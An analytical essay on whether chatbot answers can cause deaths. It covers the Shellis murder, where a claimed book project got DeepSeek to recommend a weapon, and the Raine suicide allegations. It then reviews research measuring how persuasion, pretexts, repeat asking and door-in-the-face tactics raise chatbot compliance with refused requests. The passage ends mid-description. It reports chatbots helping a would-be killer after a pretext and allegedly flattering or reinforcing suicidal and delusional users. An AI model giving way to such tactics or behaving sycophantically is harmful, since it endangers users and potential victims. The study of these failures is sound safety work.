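# Whether a chatbot's answer can lead to a death: persuasive users, refusals and the people who act

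## How a chatbot's reply could lead to a death

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary written language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or DeepSeek's chatbot. Since 2023, families, police and prosecutors in several countries have linked conversations with chatbots to suicides and killings. Some people asked for help with a plan, and a few got it only after persuading a chatbot that had first refused. Others did not ask for such help, but their families blame weeks or months of conversation that fed a delusion or a wish to die.

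Whether the chatbot can count as a cause of any of these deaths depends partly on how "cause" is defined. It also depends on what the program does when it replies and how much has to happen between the reply and a death.

### What the program has to go on

A chatbot generates its replies with a model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. When the user writes back, the process starts again from the longer conversation.

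So anything a user typed earlier can change the model's later replies. If someone writes "I am a nurse", that sentence becomes part of the input for the replies that follow, and replies suited to a nurse become more likely. The calculation doesn't check whether the sentence is true. If a nurse and someone pretending to be a nurse type the same words, the model receives the same input and calculates the same probabilities. However well it is trained, a model that has only the text cannot answer the nurse but refuse the pretender. Its designers can only choose how it should respond to everyone who might send that text.

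Companies can use information from outside the conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from how they use their account. A company can also run a classifier, a separate program that checks messages or replies and can block or flag them. These measures help, but a company can't infer much about a user's intentions from an age estimate, and a classifier that sees only the text lacks outside information, just as the model does.

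Companies mostly rely on refusal training, the part of training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how. The drawback is that harmless people often ask alarming questions, and the model may refuse them too. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 999 of every 1,000 people who ask a certain question are novelists, students or merely curious, and one means to hurt somebody. A model that always declines produces 999 false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, to withhold the answer from one person who may well find it elsewhere. That looks like a mistake if the question is about household objects, but it looks justified if the question is about growing a dangerous pathogen, since the harm could be enormous and the answer is harder to find.

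People get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks take technical skill, but others take only a false reason or a claimed role, which people also use to persuade each other. A persuasive user is someone who succeeds this way. Researchers who test refusals usually report a compliance rate, the share of test conversations in which the model provides what it should have refused to provide.

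### From request to harm

Even if the model answers, several more steps must follow before someone dies, and the reply matters only if certain conditions are met at each step.

1. **Someone asks.** The request has to bear on the harm. The person may already have made up their mind by this point, since people often ask how to do a thing after they have settled on doing it.
2. **The model refuses or answers.** A refusal makes a difference only if it survives the next attempt, and only if the person does not then get the same thing from a search engine, a book or another chatbot.
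3. **The person reads the reply.** If the reply is to help, it has to contain something the person lacked. How much more someone can do with the model than with other available sources is the model's uplift. A wrong answer can matter too: it can spoil an attack, or make something dangerous look safe.
4. **The person decides.** The reply has to alter a decision about whether to act, or about when, how or against whom.
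5. **The person acts, and someone is hurt.** Nobody steps in, and the person's nerve holds. Whatever the reply altered must also still matter to the outcome. If a reply moves a killer from one weapon to another and either would have been fatal, it has changed how the victim died and not whether.

One can put the whole chain into a single comparison. Hold everything else about the person and the situation fixed, and the effect of an answer on the risk of a death is

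$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{answer}) - P(\text{death} \mid \text{refusal}).$$

The second term is not zero, because it includes everything the person might do after a refusal, such as looking elsewhere, guessing, giving up, or going ahead with what they already know. With many users, researchers can estimate something like this difference by giving one group access to a model and another group none. After a single death, they can observe only what happened and have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened from what is known about the person. Lawyers ask a similar question when they look for a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. They then ask whether someone else's later free choice was a superseding cause, which the law treats as breaking the causal link.

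### Informing, encouraging and acting

A reply can affect this chain at different points. Most simply, it can give information, which affects what a person is able to do. Information can help someone who has already decided to act, but it may have no effect on someone who doesn't want to hurt anybody.

Encouragement can influence a person's decision to act without giving them any new facts, so a measure of uplift can miss it entirely. At a trial at Basildon Crown Court in England in September 2026, the prosecutor told jurors that the defendant, a supermarket manager named Banham, had accepted encouragement from ChatGPT while ignoring words of caution from people close to him, Columbia Gorge News reported. Banham had admitted possessing a device but denied intending injury or damage. One message from the chatbot praised him for "paying attention in a world addicted to denial." This praise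 would not help anyone build a device, but it may have made Banham surer of himself. It is unclear from the prosecutor's account how sure he was before.

The third possibility requires an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can run programs, send messages or place orders as well as write text. An agent's output may itself be the harmful act, or part of it. The person still chooses to give the instruction, but has fewer chances to hesitate afterwards because no human has to carry out the steps.

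In practice these run together. A practical answer that comes without any objection may also feel like permission.

A persuasive user responds to a model's refusal by giving a reason that makes an answer more likely. But the model can also influence the user, and then there may be no refusal, because the user never asks for anything forbidden. Much of the worry here concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user and approve what the user says. A frightened man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are plotting against him, the chatbot agrees, and he returns the next day with more evidence. The man and the chatbot influence each other, since his words prompt the agreement that then strengthens his belief. Training a model to recognise false pretexts would do little to help him, because he means what he says.

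### The killing of Angela Shellis

Angela Shellis was a 45-year-old teaching assistant who lived in Prestatyn, on the north coast of Wales, with her younger son, Tristan Roberts. In the early hours of 24 October 2025, less than two weeks after his eighteenth birthday, Roberts led her to a nature reserve and killed her with a hammer. He pleaded guilty to murder. On 25 March 2026 Mold Crown Court sentenced him to life with a minimum term of 22 and a half years.

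According to The Independent's *Teenager jailed for life after killing his mother with a hammer* (2026), the court heard at the sentencing hearing that Roberts had asked DeepSeek which of two weapons was better for a murder, and that it refused to answer. When he asked again, saying he was writing a book about serial killers, the chatbot compared the two weapons and recommended one. Roberts also asked it about removing traces of blood, but the court reports do not include its reply.

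In the terms above, Roberts was a persuasive user, and he obtained information. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the chatbot urged him on. If its answer had an approving tone, the approval was for a book, taking the conversation at face value.

The story about the book probably got Roberts the answer, but the sequence alone does not prove it. Because a model picks tokens with some randomness, it can refuse a question once and answer the same question a minute later. To separate the effect of the pretext from the effect of asking twice, someone would have to ask the question many times, with and without the pretext, on the model that Roberts used.

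The chatbot's answer probably gave Roberts little that he lacked. In *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks*, the judge, Rowlands (2026), described several hours of internet research into methods of killing, the use of weapons, the removal of blood and DNA, and the disposal of a body. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026) describes similar research and the purchase of knives and an axe. Roberts was using plenty of other sources, and his question to the chatbot was about ordinary objects.

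There is more evidence about his decision, and most of it has nothing to do with DeepSeek. Elliott (2026), in *Misogynistic teen jailed for life after murdering mother in hammer attack*, reported that he had planned the murder for three weeks. He announced it on Discord, an online chat service. The BBC's Iwan and Easedale reported in *Woman-hating teen shared murder plans on Discord before killing mum* that Discord removed him several times, that he kept coming back, using 16 aliases in all, and that he waited until he was 18 to buy his weapons. He blamed his mother for his troubles and wrote that he was killing her for "revenge, justice, vengeance". The Independent reported that in other posts he discussed killing her in very different ways, which suggests that he was more certain about killing her than about how he would do it.

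Roberts's state of mind was partly in dispute. The defence barrister, David Elias, said that deteriorating mental health must have contributed, but accepted that it gave Roberts no defence. Herald.Wales' *Victim begged son to call 999 during prolonged and “distressing” ordeal* adds that Elias spoke of signs of psychosis, though it differs from the other reports on some details, such as the device Roberts used to record the attack. The psychiatrist whose report was before the court found no mental disorder that would have substantially affected Roberts's behaviour. Rowlands accepted that Roberts knew what he was doing and could have controlled himself.

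Other people had seen the danger. On 17 October Shellis messaged a social worker and friends to say that her son had bought a knife and a hammer. The next day she wrote a note wondering whether she would be safe in her room that night. Her elder son had not wanted to leave her alone in the house with his brother. After the sentencing, Denbighshire County Council said that it and its partner organisations had referred the case to the North Wales Safeguarding Board, according to Wales Online's *Teenager asked AI 'what's the best weapon for murder'*. Someone might have intervened at several points, most of which did not depend on a chatbot's reply.

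Accounts of the case differ on how much the chatbot mattered. Rowlands never mentioned it, and neither did the Crown Prosecution Service in its public statement. *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the chatbot's role as "pivotal" and the advice as "directly facilitating the crime". An AI system generated that text from news coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as the organisation's official view. The court evidence does not support a word like "pivotal". The judge's silence is not strong evidence that the chatbot was unimportant, though, because his task was to measure how much blame Roberts bore, and that hardly depends on whether a murderer did his research with a chatbot or a search engine.

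The date of Roberts's exchange with DeepSeek would help show whether the answer could have influenced his choice of weapon, but the press reports don't give it. Rowlands dated the purchase of the hammer that Roberts used to 18 October. If the exchange came before that, the answer could have influenced what he bought. If it came after, he already had the murder weapon, and the answer could at most have settled a choice between things he owned or made him more confident in that choice. The reports also leave out whether Roberts relied on the answer and what else passed between him and the chatbot.

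Roberts would very likely have killed his mother even if DeepSeek had kept refusing, given his weeks of planning, his stated motive and the weapons in his room. He might have typed the question into a search engine or picked a weapon himself. But this is a judgement about his character and circumstances, and no court has tested it. Because he had pleaded guilty, the prosecution did not need to prove his motive, and nobody at the hearing had reason to ask what he would have done after a second refusal.

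## Three views on whether the chatbot is a cause

DeepSeek's answer was probably not a but-for cause of Angela Shellis's death. But some people who ask whether a chatbot caused a death want to know whether it contributed at all, even alongside much bigger influences. Others want to know whether the company should be held responsible. That is a separate question, because a company can be careless without its product changing what happens, or take every reasonable care and still sell a product that leads to a death.

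Much of the public argument concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and both sides' accounts of the conversations are still allegations.

### The person is the cause

A murderer may use a road map, a kitchen knife and a library card, but hardly anyone calls these things causes of the death. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in a similar way. Its spokesperson Kate Waters called it "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people every day", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). She was responding to claims that ChatGPT had helped the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

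Put together from OpenAI's statements in the two cases, the argument runs like this:

1. When someone deliberately kills himself or another person, his own decision is the cause, unless something else produced that decision or gave him means he could not otherwise have had.
2. The chatbot did not produce the decision. Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and it pointed him towards help more than 100 times.
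3. The chatbot did not give him means he could not otherwise have had, because the same facts are in libraries and search engines.
4. He got its answers by breaking the terms of the service, and a maker is not answerable for a use that it forbids and tries to prevent.

Therefore the chatbot did not cause the death, and its maker is not answerable for it.

OpenAI made its points about Raine's history in a court filing on 25 November 2025. The company claimed that a full reading of his chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It added that Raine had told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. If so, other people had chances to intervene, as they did in Prestatyn.

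In the filing, OpenAI also attributed the death, so far as it can be attributed to any cause, to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists the three rules that OpenAI said Raine broke: minors need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings, which would make him a persuasive user.

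The broken rules matter to who should be held responsible for the death, but they are almost irrelevant to what caused it, since a forbidden answer can change what someone does just as much as a permitted one. "Unforeseeable" seems to me the weakest word in the list, because a company that writes a rule against bypassing its safeguards has foreseen that people will try. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, went further, saying that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

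The claim that the information is available elsewhere is harder to dismiss. OpenAI also relied on it in the Florida case. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told The Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find "across public sources on the internet", PBS reported. In the Raine case, OpenAI said that Raine had obtained information elsewhere, including from another AI platform. If true, that is better evidence than the fact that he could have searched for it. But the other platform's maker could make the same argument about ChatGPT, and then neither company would ever be answerable.

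Someone who could have found the information elsewhere still might not have found it, understood it and used it. In a library, he has to find the right page and judge whether it applies to him. A chatbot can pick out the relevant part, fit it to the circumstances he describes and answer his next question. Defenders of the first view can reply that search engines and online forums already do much of this, and that a determined person won't give up over a little extra work. How much that work matters is a factual question, and the answer surely varies with the subject.

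The availability claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint about bypassed safeguards. If the answers gave Raine nothing he lacked, it hardly matters that he got round the warnings. OpenAI could say that safeguards are still worth having for other users, such as those who would not look elsewhere, and lawyers often plead defences that conflict. But anyone who believes the first view, rather than just arguing it in court, should decide how much protection the safeguards gave.

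Critics mostly attack the second premise, that the chatbot did not change the person's decision. The Decoder reported that families suing over the Florida shooting describe ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations. If they are right, comparing it to maps and knives misses an important difference. OpenAI replies that the families have quoted selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said that the original complaint used portions of Raine's chats that "require more context", and that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal.

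The chatbot's more than 100 referrals to help could support either side, depending on the context. The family's lawyers say that Raine was sending more than 300 messages a day by April, so the referrals may have been a small share of the conversation. The count also doesn't show what came after each referral, and a suggestion to call someone probably does less good if the conversation then returns to its earlier subject.

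### The chatbot can be a cause, and its maker answerable

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, compares ChatGPT to a person. If a person had given its answers, he said, "we would be charging them with murder" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a shop assistant who answers a customer's questions without suspecting anything is not a murderer, so the person's guilt would depend on what they knew or should have guessed. The families' lawyers don't need the comparison, because they argue about how the company designed its product, and a product can be dangerous whether or not it knows anything.

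Their fullest statement is Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case. With the arguments of allied campaigners added, it comes to this:

1. ChatGPT adapts its replies to one person and retains what he has told it.
2. Its maker designed it to keep him talking.
3. In a vulnerable person, months of such conversation can strengthen a wish to die or a delusion, and draw him away from people who might have stopped him. The same conversation can supply practical help.
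4. The maker could foresee this and could have built the product to stop.
5. A maker whose design contributes substantially to a foreseeable death, which a safer design would have prevented, is answerable for it even if the user performs the last act.

Therefore a chatbot can be a cause of a death, and its maker answerable.

The lawyers call the design a "substantial factor", so their argument allows for other causes, such as illness, loneliness and the person's own decision.

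Nobody seriously disputes that ChatGPT adapts to its user. The complaint describes a memory feature, switched on by default, that saved details about Raine and used them in later replies. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that tests online platforms: "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one". Unlike a book on suicide, which has the same words for every reader, ChatGPT replies differently to a cheerful user and a desperate one.

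The lawyers point to flattery, expressions of sympathy and offers to continue as ways the chatbot keeps people talking. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety service, relays CCDH's complaint that 99% of ChatGPT's responses in CCDH's tests included a prompt to continue. Meetali Jain is the founding director of Tech Justice Law, a group that has brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI. She alleges in Tech Justice Law (2026) that the company's models are designed to manipulate emotions, "seizing on individual vulnerabilities to keep them in conversation". The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes products "optimized to harvest user intimacy". The Center is not an independent source, because it advised lawyers for the Raines.

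In the complaint, the lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than the complaint makes it look, because OpenAI was describing an update it released roughly two weeks after he died. The admission shows that OpenAI could release a sycophantic version of the model, but not how sycophantic the version Raine used was.

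The lawyers rely most on OpenAI's own rules for its models. Its 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the model "should not change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. A revision in February 2025 removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content and moved it under a heading about taking extra care. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI replaced a clear rule to refuse with instructions to keep engaging.

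I think the lawyers overstate the change. They read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the definition they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Someone who writes that he feels hopeless is not asking for any of that. The 2024 rule also told the model to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources, and the 2025 version still forbade it to encourage or enable self-harm. A well-meaning designer might want a chatbot to stay with a suicidal person because cutting him off could leave him alone at the worst moment. The lawyers answer that the two instructions can't both work, since a model that must never leave the conversation will eventually reinforce what the person believes. They also cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying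 it is not human and directing the user to people who can help.

In the complaint, the lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard stop and chose not to use one where lives were at stake. Their main example is that ChatGPT refuses to print the full text of a book still under copyright. CCDH makes a similar argument by comparing companies. It reports that Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused to help plan attacks while most chatbots did not, and concludes: "The guardrails exist. Most companies are choosing not to use them". beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces CCDH's summary.

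These examples prove that a chatbot can refuse, but not that it can refuse the right people without doing too much harm to others. A request for a whole book is easy to recognise, and refusing it does little harm. A hard stop on conversations about suicide would wrongly cut off some people, including bereaved parents and people who need to talk. The lawyers' best reply is that Raine's case was not borderline. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and had recorded that he was 16. But they also allege that the last photograph he uploaded, on the night he died, scored zero for self-harm risk. They present this as a scandal, though it also suggests that automatic detection was less reliable than their argument requires.

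As for foresight, OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. It said it had learned this "over time", which does not show whether it knew before Raine died.

OpenAI mainly disputes the third premise. It argues that Raine had suicidal thoughts before the conversations, so the conversations did not create them. The families have two replies. The first is that a person who has had such thoughts for years has also survived them for years, so the thoughts alone don't explain why he died when he did. The second is that some users allegedly had no such history. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, who was 15, had no mental health problems before ChatGPT led him into conversations about life as suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That would answer OpenAI's argument in his case,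 but failing to find another cause doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause, since teenagers hide things from their families and the police.

Ahmed makes a similar claim about violence. He wrote that a user can move within minutes from "a vague impulse" to a detailed plan, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported. CCDH's testers were only posing as would-be attackers, so they could show that chatbots would provide a plan, but not that the plan would turn a real person's impulse into an intention.

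Sometimes the second view rests on what the company failed to do after the conversation. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes how OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the suspect in a Canadian school shooting eight months before the attack. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI could be blamed for failing to warn the police even if no reply influenced the shooter. The company has said that too many referrals could distress young people whom the police visit unannounced. In the Florida litigation, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

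Eight American states took up parts of the argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their claims about sycophancy, imitation of human emotion and guardrails that are easy to bypass. The states' main charge, however, is that the company made unfounded promises of safety, and those promises could be false even if no conversation had caused a death.

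### It depends on what the answer adds

Both arguments so far try to settle the matter for chatbots in general. Developers' safety rules and research on uplift suggest a third approach, which is to ask how much a particular kind of answer changes. I know of no canonical statement of it, but one can reconstruct it:

1. An answer contributes to deaths only so far as it makes them more likely than a refusal would have.
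2. For most harmful requests the difference is small, because the information is easy to find and finding it was never the hard part.
3. In a few fields, such as biological weapons, expert knowledge is a large part of what stops people, and one success could kill thousands.
4. Refusals and other barriers have costs, which fall mostly on harmless users.

Therefore most answers are at most minor causes of harm, a few could be major ones, and the strongest barriers belong around those few.

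Some arithmetic shows why the third premise carries so much weight. Let $q$ be the share of askers who mean harm, $u$ the amount by which an answer raises such a person's chance of succeeding, and $D$ the number of people who die if he does. If the answer makes no difference to anybody else, the expected number of extra deaths per answer is

$$q \times u \times D.$$

Suppose, as before, that one in 1,000 people who ask means harm, and that the answer raises that person's chance of success by one in 10,000 (both numbers are invented). If success means one death, there is on average one extra death per 10 million answers. If success means 10,000 deaths, the expected number is one death per 1,000 answers, although the deaths would come very rarely and all at once. A rule that makes sense in the first case would therefore be reckless in the second, even though the uplift is the same.

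OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, roughly follows this logic. The April 2025 version focuses on severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For biological and chemical weapons, the test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what other tools would provide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise ties stronger protections to what a model would enable people to do.

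Clinicians have also graded requests by danger within a single subject. Fortune (2025) reported that Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his co-authors worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to sort 30 questions about suicide by risk. Questions about statistics ranked low and specific questions about how to do it ranked high. A person who disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice fell in the middle, although that person is not asking for dangerous information. The clinicians evidently worried about how a bad reply might affect the person as well as what it might teach them.

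Holders of the second view object that measurements of uplift usually leave out encouragement, so they deny that most harmful text changes little. Defenders of the third view can accept this objection and include encouragement in the measurement. The $u$ in the expression above is not restricted to information, so researchers could compare people's intentions after different conversations just as they compare their abilities. But a chatbot that contributes to one suicide at a time, however often it happens, will not count under frameworks built around thousands of deaths.

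A small average can also mislead because it could mean either that an answer has almost no effect on anyone, or that it has a large effect on a few people and none on nearly everyone else. With hundreds of millions of users, even one extra death for every 10 million answers could mean multiple deaths. We also can't tell from an average whether the Raines' son was one of the few people strongly affected.

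Someone who holds the first view will object to the opening premise instead. They might say that selling kitchen knives makes stabbings slightly more likely, but the shop doesn't commit them. The best reply is that designers can decide what a model should refuse without first settling who deserves blame. That reply works for designing barriers, but it doesn't answer the moral question, which a court deciding one family's case can't avoid.

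### Where the views part

The three views differ on six questions. The first five are largely factual, though several also involve values, and the last is mostly moral.

1. How easily can an ordinary person talk a model out of a refusal? If it takes persistence and deceit, OpenAI's complaint of misuse has some force. If one plausible sentence is enough, the maker should have expected it.
2. Could better refusal training have held, and how many harmless people would it turn away? The charge that a safer design was available depends on this, and so does the price of adopting it.
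3. How much does an answer add to what a person could do anyway? The first view needs the amount to be small almost everywhere, while the third expects large exceptions.
4. Can a conversation change what a person wants, or does it mostly bring out what was already there? The families' case depends on the answer more than on anything else.
5. Does the comparison with a tool survive when the model carries out the steps itself? A library has never placed an order or sent a message for a reader.
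6. When does a person's own choice relieve those who influenced it? Most people would give a calm adult's decision more weight than that of a 16-year-old in despair, and the law has to decide how much more.

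## Whether a persuasive user can talk a model into helping

The strength of OpenAI's complaint about misuse depends partly on how easily users get past refusals. Researchers measure this by sending a model the same request many times, with and without social pressure, and counting how often it helps. A team based at the Wharton School ran the largest experiment of this kind. The team includes Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who sorted the ways people influence each other into seven principles, such as deferring to experts and returning favours.

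### The Wharton experiment

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers started with the US government's schedules of controlled drugs and its list of regulated chemicals, sorted the substances into six types and tried candidates on the models in a pilot. They then drew one substance of each type.

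For each principle they wrote a pair of prompts. One prompt used the principle, and the other, the control, had a similar length, tone and context but left the principle out. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times:

$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000 \text{ conversations}.$$

Newer models often hedge, so the researchers used three grades. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a reply with a specific procedure counted as full compliance. Another model graded the replies. Two people also independently graded a sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect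 match.

Compliance averaged 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those rises were statistically significant. The principles differed a good deal:

| Principle | What the persuasion relies on | Control | With persuasion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
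| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the total gain. Without it, the average gain would be 12 points instead of 16.

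Meincke and colleagues think that models pick up these patterns from human writing and from training that rewards polite, cooperative replies. This explanation fits a result that Meincke and Shapiro described to Dolan: citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

A year earlier, the team had run a simpler version, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. For the insults, commitment raised compliance from 19% to 100%, and time pressure from 13% to 85%. Persuasion also had an effect in a further 98,000 conversations with other insults and substances.

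The gain fell from almost 39 points to 16 between the two studies. The researchers changed both the models and the requests, and calling somebody a jerk is a much easier request than providing a drug recipe. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop, if any, came from better safety training.

There is better evidence that newer models respond differently to persuasion. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when these models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet". In one case the written reasoning described the user as trying "to butter me up". The researchers then made their cues less obvious, so the 51.3% comes from prompts that specialists had adjusted after seeing what failed. A clumsy user might do worse. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user needs no special expertise. It's true that nobody has to write code, but knowing which kind of flattery will backfire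 is a sort of expertise.

### What the averages leave out

The control figure of 35.3% describes requests chosen for being borderline, so it doesn't mean that models grant a third of dangerous requests. The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That choice suits an experiment on persuasion, because persuasion can't increase compliance with a request that a model always grants. With other substances, the team could have got almost any starting figure.

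The figures also count partial help. Dolan says the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of conversations, so a reply that gave no quantities would count. The share of users who would have received a full procedure must be lower, but the two averages don't show by how much.

Meincke and colleagues measured how often a user can get past a model's refusal. They graded a reply as full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure with specifics such as temperatures or yields, but a model can invent those, and their summary of the study mentions no check by a chemist. The results therefore don't show whether a full procedure would have worked. A persuasive user might receive a recipe that fails, or one that injures the person who tries it.

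The school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reported that persuasion could "more than double the odds" of compliance. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the two averages give a ratio of

$$\frac{0.513 / 0.487}{0.353 / 0.647} \approx 1.9.$$

That is slightly less than double the odds. Averaging over models and substances with different starting rates tends to pull an odds ratio towards 1, so the ratio for a typical model and substance could well exceed 2. Compliance itself rose by less than half, though many readers will take "double the odds" to mean that it became twice as common.

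The ratio also varies widely from case to case. Knowledge at Wharton gives an example where an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance from 6% to 66%, an odds ratio of about 30. If a model grants a request 1% of the time, the average ratio of 1.9 would raise that to about 2%, while a ratio of 30 would raise it to about 23%. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer for the requests that matter most, those that a model almost always refuses.

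In the control column, compliance ranges from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same for every principle. Only the neutral text around the question changed, and it moved compliance by as much as 38 points, slightly more than the strongest principle did.

In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the control for commitment is just the question, without a scene or story. If the controls for the other substances had the same form, asking plainly succeeded 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all succeeded less often. The average over all seven principles was 51%, only 4 points above asking plainly.

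This doesn't undermine the experiment as a study of social cues, since the team isolated the effect of an expert's name by comparing two prompts that differed only in the name. But a persuasive user chooses between telling a story and telling none. For more than half of the principles, the story as a whole apparently made models less likely to help, and the social cue made up only part of the loss. Models would have given much of the help they gave in this experiment to someone who didn't try to persuade them.

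### Asking again

Someone who meets a refusal can also just try again. If each try had the same chance of success $p$ and the tries were independent, like tosses of a coin, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With the Wharton averages, at least one of three tries would succeed 73% of the time without persuasion and 88% with it. On this calculation, three plain requests are more likely to work than one persuasive request, and a refusal protects hardly anybody.

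The tries are not independent, though, because 35.3% is an average over requests that a model treats very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always refuses half of the requests and grants the other half 70.6% of the time. The average is still 35.3%, but three tries succeed only 49% of the time, because repetition doesn't help with the first half. If a model always grants some requests and never grants the others, a second try adds nothing. A user who sends the same words in a fresh conversation each time will therefore succeed within three tries less than 73% of the time on average.

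How much lower depends on how consistently models refuse the same request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected thousands of requests from public test sets, put them to six models and sent most of the refused ones again in four fresh conversations. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15% of the refused requests got a mixture of answers and refusals, so most refusals don't seem to be due to chance. Jordan left the most harmful requests out of this second round, and models may refuse those even more consistently. The Wharton study deliberately used substances that got a mixture of answers and refusals, so repeating a request would help more with them than with most things a model refuses.

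Trying again within the same conversation is different, because the refusal stays in the text from which the model computes its next reply. Jordan cites a study from 2025 in which attempts to get harmful content succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model refused in its first response. Part of that gap must come from differences between the requests, since the model is most likely to refuse the worst ones at the start.

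A user who changes approach between tries may succeed more often than these results suggest. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* that a model that initially refuses a request may grant it after several turns of ordinary argument, though the models mostly kept refusing on the topics they resisted most.

Tristan Roberts changed his approach by telling DeepSeek that he was writing a book. If DeepSeek's refusals were as consistent as those Jordan studied, a second plain request would probably have failed, and the pretext is probably why DeepSeek helped. But Jordan tested only models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and there is some reason to think DeepSeek's refusals were much less consistent.

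### Asking for less

Haggling is another ordinary response to a refusal. In one version, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, a person asks for far too much, accepts the refusal, and then asks for what they wanted from the start. In the original field experiment, which Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller one.

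Jordan tried this on nine models in August 2026. The main set had 60 questions, each asking for a harsh opinion about real institutions, such as which company in an industry is the least honest. The larger request was for a ranking of all the institutions in question, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan asked each model every question ten times in each condition. A reply counted as compliance only if two judging models from other companies agreed.

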